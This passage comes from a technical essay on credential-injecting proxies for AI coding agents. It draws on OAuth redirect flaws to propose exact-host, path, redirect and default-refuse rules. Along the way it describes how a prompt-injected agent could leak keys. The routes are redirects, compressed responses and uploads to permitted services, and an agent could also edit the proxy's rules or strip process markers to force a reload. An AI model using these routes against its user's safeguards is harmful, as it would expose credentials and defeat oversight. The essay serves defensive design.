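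A test has to include names like those in the table, because unrelated hosts would not reveal any of the wrong acceptances. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI, that adds a credential only to requests for a configured host. A call to GitHub succeeded, three echo services received no key, and OpenAI's API rejected requests because they had no key. All 16 checks passed, but any of the five rules, rewritten for the vault's configured hosts, would also have refused the echo services and OpenAI.

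### Exact hosts, and when a wildcard is safe

Exact matching should be the default for a proxy, as it now is for redirect URIs, and it is less of a burden here. Developers of OAuth clients wanted patterns because they had a new address for every preview or customer. A service usually publishes only one or a few host names for its API. Gondolin advises users to prefer `api.github.com` to `*.github.com`. If a user leaves out a host that the agent needs, the request fails and the user can add it.

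As with redirect URIs, an exact rule does not help if the company abandons `api.example.com` itself.

A wildcard is safe only if one party controls every name it covers. OAuth developers write patterns for their own domains, so they can at least inspect the DNS records. Users of a secret proxy normally write rules for another company's domain. The pattern `.*\.stripe\.com$` from Tokenizer (2023) has the correct syntax, but its safety depends on how well Stripe manages its subdomains, which its customers can hardly check.

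The pattern `*.amazonaws.com` fails this test because Amazon gives public names under `amazonaws.com` to machines that its customers rent. If the secret were an ordinary bearer key, an attacker could rent a machine and have the key sent there. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules*, part of the documentation for a tool that manages developers' secrets, nevertheless uses this pattern in an example. The pattern is defensible there because requests to Amazon's services carry a signature computed from the secret key instead of the key itself, and the signature covers the host name. The agent's software signs each request with a placeholder, and the proxy replaces that signature with one made from the real key. An attacker's rented machine would receive a signature for a request to itself, which is of little use anywhere else.

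### Keeping the rules away from the agent

A secret proxy whose rules the agent can edit has the same weakness as an MCP server with open registration.

Varlock keeps its rules in a file called `.env.schema`, which a coding agent may well be able to edit. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions could add `attacker.example` to a key's permitted hosts. The running proxy keeps using the old rules until someone reloads the file, and it rejects reloads from inside the agent's session. But Varlock warns that this check depends on markers in the agent's own process. An agent that removes the markers can trigger the reload. Varlock therefore recommends a sandbox until it has built an approval step outside the agent's reach.

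*Airlock* (2026) describes a research system with much stronger separation. The agent runs in one virtual machine, and the credentials and the rule-checking program are in another. The hardware separates the two machines' memory, except for a region they use to exchange requests. An agent that took over its whole machine, including the operating system, would still have to send each request to the other machine for checking. The design has run only on prototypes, because no commercial processor had the necessary features when the paper appeared.

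Someone still has to decide what the rules should be. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) found that a coding agent that asks the user to confirm each sensitive action would interrupt them on 45% to 57% of its tool calls in benchmark runs. Zhao argues that users then habitually approve without reading. People change proxy rules far less often, so the problem should be milder, but an agent that proposes a new host for every task could recreate it. Aegis OS lets an operator approve an unlisted host once or for a limited time. The time limit only partly reduces the damage from a careless approval, since one request is enough to give a key away.

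### When no rule applies

A proxy should withhold a key if nobody has said where it may go. Starpod does the opposite. Its matching function begins with this test:

```
if allowed_hosts.is_empty() {
    return true;
}
```

An empty list therefore permits every host. The program cannot distinguish a user who wants no restriction from one who forgot to write a list. A user who deletes the last permitted host, perhaps to stop the key from being used, instead allows the key to go anywhere. authentik made a related mistake with an empty list of redirect URIs. A user who wants to permit every host should have to write `*`.

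Coder's rules engine, which limits the web requests that an agent can make, refuses any request that matches no rule. But if a rule leaves out the domain, method or path, the missing part matches everything. A rule that consists only of `method=GET` therefore permits `GET` requests to every host. Any rule that releases a key should be required to specify the host.

Each key's list of permitted hosts must also be separate from the list of hosts the agent may contact. Zhao counts sending a secret to the wrong permitted host as a separate attack. Suppose an agent may contact both a billing service and a public text-sharing site. If the proxy checked only whether the agent may contact the host, the agent could send the billing key to the public site.

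Refusing requests by default makes some legitimate ones fail, and a frustrated user may then write a rule that is too broad. Clearly displaying the rules in force helps with this. The command `fnox proxy rules` prints them without fetching any secrets, so a user can check a change before running the agent, as fnox recommends.

### A fresh check at every redirect

A proxy can guard against open redirectors by returning every redirect to the agent, or by checking the new address before following it. Gondolin follows redirects on the host machine, outside the agent's virtual machine, and checks each new target against its policy before fetching it.

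The proxy has to check each redirect against the list of destinations permitted for the key. If the billing service redirects to the text-sharing site and the proxy checks only whether the agent may contact that site, it will allow the redirect with the real key still in the header. The proxy can prevent this by building each redirected request from the agent's original request, which contains only the placeholder, and inserting the key only after the new destination passes the check.

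Checking the target does not help if the redirect itself contains the key. Some services take the key in the query, and a careless one may copy the whole query into the redirect:

```
GET /v1/export?api_key=REAL-KEY
Host: api.example.com

HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://files.example.com/export?api_key=REAL-KEY
```

If the proxy returns this response unchanged, the agent can read the key. *Airlock* lists open redirection and echoed request headers among the ways a permitted endpoint could leak a credential in its response. The proxy should search both the headers and the body of the response for the key. A key sent in the `Authorization` header is less exposed, since services have little reason to copy that header into a redirect address.

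### Sending exactly the request that was checked

Keycloak and GitHub both had flaws in which the server checked one version of an address and the browser acted on another. A proxy can avoid this by interpreting the request once, checking the result, and building the outgoing request from that same result.

Varlock does this for paths. It first converts the path to a standard form by working out `.` and `..`, removing repeated slashes, and decoding letters and digits that did not need encoding. These three requests all become `/v1/refunds/x`:

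```
/v1/charges/../refunds/x
//v1/refunds/x
/v1/%72efunds/x
```

Innocenti and colleagues advise never sanitising an address, out of concern that the checker and the recipient would use different versions. Varlock does convert the address to a standard form, but it avoids this mismatch because it checks that form against its rules and sends the same form to the service.

The service could still interpret the converted path differently, so Varlock rejects ambiguous paths. For example, some Java web servers remove a semicolon and the text after it from each part of a path. They read `/v1/admin;x/data` as `/v1/admin/data`, while other servers take it literally. Varlock returns an error instead of forwarding such a request. It also rejects requests whose paths contain encoded slashes or backslashes.

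Letter case remains a problem because Varlock's path matching is case-sensitive, but some services ignore case. If a rule blocks `/v1/refunds/**`, an agent may get a refund through such a service by requesting `/v1/Refunds/x`. A rule that lists the permitted paths would refuse this request because the capitalised path is not on the list. When the proxy and the service treat paths differently, a list of permitted paths is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones.

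The check also has to hold after the proxy inserts the key. A few services take the key as part of the path, and a key containing a slash or `..` would change which page the request reaches. Varlock refuses to send a request if inserting the key would do this.

### An API has many paths

OAuth could require an exact match on the whole redirect URI because a login callback is one fixed address. But an agent that works with invoices may call `/v1/invoices/1041` in one request and `/v1/invoices/1042?expand=customer` in the next. Nobody can register all these addresses in advance, so a proxy can require an exact host but must match the path against a pattern.

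Path patterns cause the same problems for secret proxies as they did for OAuth providers. Even if the proxy resolves every `..` first, a rule for `/repos/example*` also permits `/repos/example-attacker/`, for the same reason that Keycloak's `https://example.com*` permitted someone else's host. Ending the fixed part with a slash, as in `/repos/example/**`, prevents this.

Misjudging a path usually does less harm in a proxy than in OAuth. Path confusion in OAuth sent an authorization code to a page where an attacker could read it. A proxy that misjudges the path still sends the key to `api.example.com`, but the agent can take an action that the rule should have forbidden. The key is at risk only if the agent can reach a path that reveals it, or if the host runs different customers' software at different paths.

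Zhao's system inserts a secret only if the domain, the method and the beginning of the converted path all match. Zhao ran 80 attacks on it in eight categories, one of which used forbidden paths on a permitted domain. None succeeded, and switching off any one component let through the attacks it was meant to stop. This is decent evidence that path rules stop attacks that host rules alone would miss. But Zhao designed both the system and the attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks Zhao did not think of.

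Path rules also help little with services built on GraphQL, a query language for APIs. These services typically receive every request at a single path, and the request body determines whether something is read or deleted. To limit what an agent can do, the operator needs a key with fewer permissions or a proxy that parses the query in the body.

### A stolen key lasts longer than a stolen code

An authorization code expires within minutes, works only once and may need a second proof, whereas an API key often works for anyone who has it until someone revokes it. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research that found many secrets accidentally published in public code repositories were still valid long afterward.

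Accepting a wrong destination is therefore worse for a proxy than for an authorization server. OAuth providers could still stop a theft at the code exchange, but there is no comparable check after a proxy has sent a key to the wrong host. The service accepts the key because it is valid, and the owner may learn of the theft only from the bill or the service's logs.

Signed requests bring some of OAuth's second protection back. Varlock can compute an HMAC, a short code made from a message and a secret key, for services that accept one. In its example for an exchange, the message combines the time, the method, the path with its query, and the body:

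```
{timestamp}{method}{pathWithQuery}{body}
```

The proxy sends this code and keeps the key. Someone who captures the request can at most repeat it, and only while the service accepts its timestamp. They cannot change the amount of a payment or use the code for a different request. The proxy computes the HMAC last, after inserting any other values, so that the code matches the bytes the service receives.

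Users cannot choose this protection on their own, because the service has to support it. If a service accepts only bearer tokens, users can limit the damage by requesting a key that expires soon or has few permissions, where available. *Airlock* recommends tokens tied to their holder, like OAuth's sender-constrained tokens, for the same reason.

### A connection without a browser

A proxy has one advantage over an authorization server, which relies on the browser to interpret the redirect and does not see which machine receives the code.

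A secret proxy opens the connection itself. As Gondolin's *Network Stack* explains, the proxy reads the agent's request and repeats it with its own web client, so the agent never gets a direct connection to the service. By default, Gondolin answers the agent's DNS queries with invented addresses and, like Infisical's proxy, looks up the real ones itself.

The proxy can also verify the server's certificate before it sends the key, which protects the key even if an attacker corrupts the DNS answer for `api.example.com`. Varlock inserts keys only after this check, and never over an unencrypted connection or one with a self-signed certificate.

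The certificate confirms that the server is entitled to the name the proxy asked for, but not that the rule should have permitted that name. The owner of `api.example.com.attacker.net` can get a valid certificate, as Praetorian's researcher did for a similar name, and so can someone who has taken over `old.example.com`.

Gondolin also checks the IP address, once when it evaluates the request and again when it opens a connection. This guards against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's domain first resolves to a harmless address and then to one inside the user's network. The address check mainly stops the agent from reaching internal services, and the certificate check is more important for protecting the key. Gondolin does not repeat the address check for a connection that is already open, but that connection still goes to the same machine.

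Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend end-to-end encryption between the client and the resource server. An intercepting proxy has to break that encryption, so it can read everything that passes between the agent and the service. Gondolin's documentation warns that the private key of Gondolin's certificate authority is also sensitive, because anyone who has it can create certificates that the agent's machine will trust.

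### What can still happen at a permitted host

An attacker may not need to send the key anywhere unusual, because binding a key to a destination limits where it goes but not what the agent or the service does with it there.

The permitted service may repeat the key in a response. Several proxies search responses for it, but Varlock describes this as an extra precaution that users should not rely on. Varlock's proxy searches only uncompressed text of up to 2 MB, and only for an exact copy of the key. The agent sets the `Accept-Encoding` header, so it can ask for a compressed response, which the proxy passes on without searching.

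Once the agent has the key, it still needs a way to get it to the attacker. If the proxy refuses all unlisted hosts, the agent can't post the key to `attacker.example`, but it may be able to store the key on the permitted service, in a place where the attacker can read it. Varlock advises users to bind a key only to hosts they trust not to return it.

An agent can also leak other data through the permitted service. Suppose it is allowed to contact a file storage service and reads malicious text containing a key for the attacker's account there. The agent then uses that key to upload a confidential document. A proxy that only replaces placeholders forwards the request unchanged, because the host is on the list and the request contains no placeholder. A proxy that always overwrites the header, as E2B's does, would at least put the document in the user's own account.

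The agent doesn't need to steal anything to do harm, because it can ask the proxy to make a damaging request with the user's own key. Kenney and colleagues rated several threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a credential to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
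| Malicious instructions in text the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| A credential with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the order is plausible. The vault helps most against the theft that host binding addresses. It barely changes the last threat, because a key that permits deleting data at the service still permits it when a proxy adds the key to the request.

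The objection is right about a proxy that has only a host list. It also applies to OAuth, where exact matching could not make the callback page itself safe. It matters most for services such as code hosts, mail services and file stores, which offer many places to leave data where a stranger will find it. A payment API offers few. Especially for the services that offer many, the user needs rules for paths and methods, a key with few permissions, and a record of what the agent did. *Airlock* holds each new encrypted web connection until it has stored a record of the connection outside the machine. An attacker who later breaks in cannot erase that record, though keeping it does not prevent misuse.

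### A rule for one key

The following rule is for an agent that reads and creates invoices through `api.example.com`. Its format is an invented extension of the one fnox uses. In a real proxy, some of the added lines would be built in or set elsewhere.

```
secret          = "BILLING_KEY"
host            = "api.example.com"
scheme          = "https"
header          = "authorization"
methods         = ["GET", "POST"]
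paths           = ["/v1/invoices", "/v1/invoices/**"]
ambiguous_paths = "refuse"
redirects       = "return-to-agent"
unmatched       = "refuse"
editable_by     = "administrator"
expires         = "2027-01-31"
```

| Line | What it does | OAuth case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `secret` | Applies the rule to one key, whatever hosts other keys may use | In a mix-up attack, a client sends one server's code to another server |
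| `host` | Permits one exact name, after lower-casing | authentik's unescaped dots and Keycloak's `https://example.com*` let in strangers' domains |
| `scheme` | Requires encryption and a valid certificate | OAuth permits an unencrypted redirect only to the user's own machine |
| `header` | Keeps the key out of the address | Homakov's page on Gist leaked codes through the `Referer` header |
| `methods` | Limits what the agent can do | GitHub approved any permission that Gist requested |
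| `paths` | Limits which parts of the service the agent can use | Booking.com registered only its origin with Facebook, so any page could receive a code |
| `ambiguous_paths` | Rejects paths that the service might read differently | Encoded parent-directory steps took NAVER's codes out of the callback's directory |
| `redirects` | Makes every new address go through the check | Booking.com's redirector forwarded the browser to an attacker's site |
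| `unmatched` | Withholds the key if no rule fits | authentik saved the first address it received when the list was empty |
| `editable_by` | Stops the agent from adding a host | MCP servers let attackers register their own addresses |
| `expires` | Makes someone review the rule | Square left old registrations in place, and the attack still worked through them |

The `header` line depends on the service. Kenney and colleagues set their vault to send a key for FRED, an economic data service, in the `Authorization` header, but FRED takes keys in the query string. The call failed, and no key leaked. If a service accepts keys in either the header or the query string, the header is better. Naming one header also keeps the key out of others, such as `User-Agent`, that services often log or pass on.

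The list includes `POST` because this agent has to create invoices. The rule for an agent that only reads invoices should permit only `GET`, and the user should ask the billing service for a read-only key, which stays read-only even if it leaks.
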